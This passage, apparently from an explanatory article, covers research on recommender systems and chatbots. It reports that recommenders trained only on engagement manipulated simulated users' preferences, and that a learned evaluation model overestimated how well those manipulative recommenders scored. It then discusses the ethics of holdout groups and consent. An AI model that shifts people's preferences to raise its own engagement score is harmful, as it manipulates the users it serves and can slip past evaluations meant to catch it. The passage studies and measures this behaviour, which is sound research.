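Recommenders trained on engagement alone pushed users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Adding the other two scores largely prevented this but reduced engagement somewhat. The added scores worked almost as well when the researchers trained the recommender on the learned model of users.

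The learned model overestimated the scores of the manipulative recommenders, though. It estimated a total of 7.17 for the recommender that had trained on the model for engagement, when the true total was 3.36. For the recommender trained on all three scores, the estimate of 15.15 was close to the true 15.52. The model still ranked the recommenders correctly, but a company that set a minimum score for release could have released a manipulative one.

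The method needs a reasonably accurate formula for how people choose, although in simulation it tolerated some error in that formula. It also needs records from varied recommenders, because a network trained only on people's reactions to news can't predict how conspiracy videos will affect them. The researchers designed the simulated users so that a recommender would gain from manipulating them, and they expect real preferences to change in more complicated ways. A company could check the estimates by showing the random feed to a small, randomly chosen group of users and comparing their later choices with the predictions.

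### The ethics of withholding and exposing

Uğurel and Yabe (2026) used simulated travellers in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* because they thought that randomly withholding recommendations on a large scale would raise ethical and commercial concerns. The ethical concern is strongest for products such as therapy chatbots, where someone kept in the holdout group for a year could go that long with untreated depression.

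But if nobody knows whether a service helps, the people who receive it are also taking a risk. The video platform expected its bedtime reminders to reduce late-night use, but they increased it. Without a control group, the platform might have sent them to everyone and never found out. Medical researchers generally accept random assignment when experts are uncertain which treatment is better, and the same standard would justify many holdout groups for new chatbots. It wouldn't justify giving people a version that the developers had good reason to think was harmful, just to measure the damage.

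Consent makes a study fairer but less representative. Zhao and colleagues told participants what they would have to give up and offered $40 for each week without AI, so anyone who wanted more money didn't take part. Higher payments would attract some of them, but might also tempt someone who relies on a chatbot in a crisis to go without it. Companies that create holdout groups without telling anyone avoid this selection bias, but the people in them can't object or look for help elsewhere.

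A company could promise to give the holdout group access as soon as the service proved helpful. This would be kinder to the people in the group, but it would end the comparison early and could miss harms that appear later. For example, a chatbot that relieves loneliness in its first month may still make people less willing to see their friends after a year.
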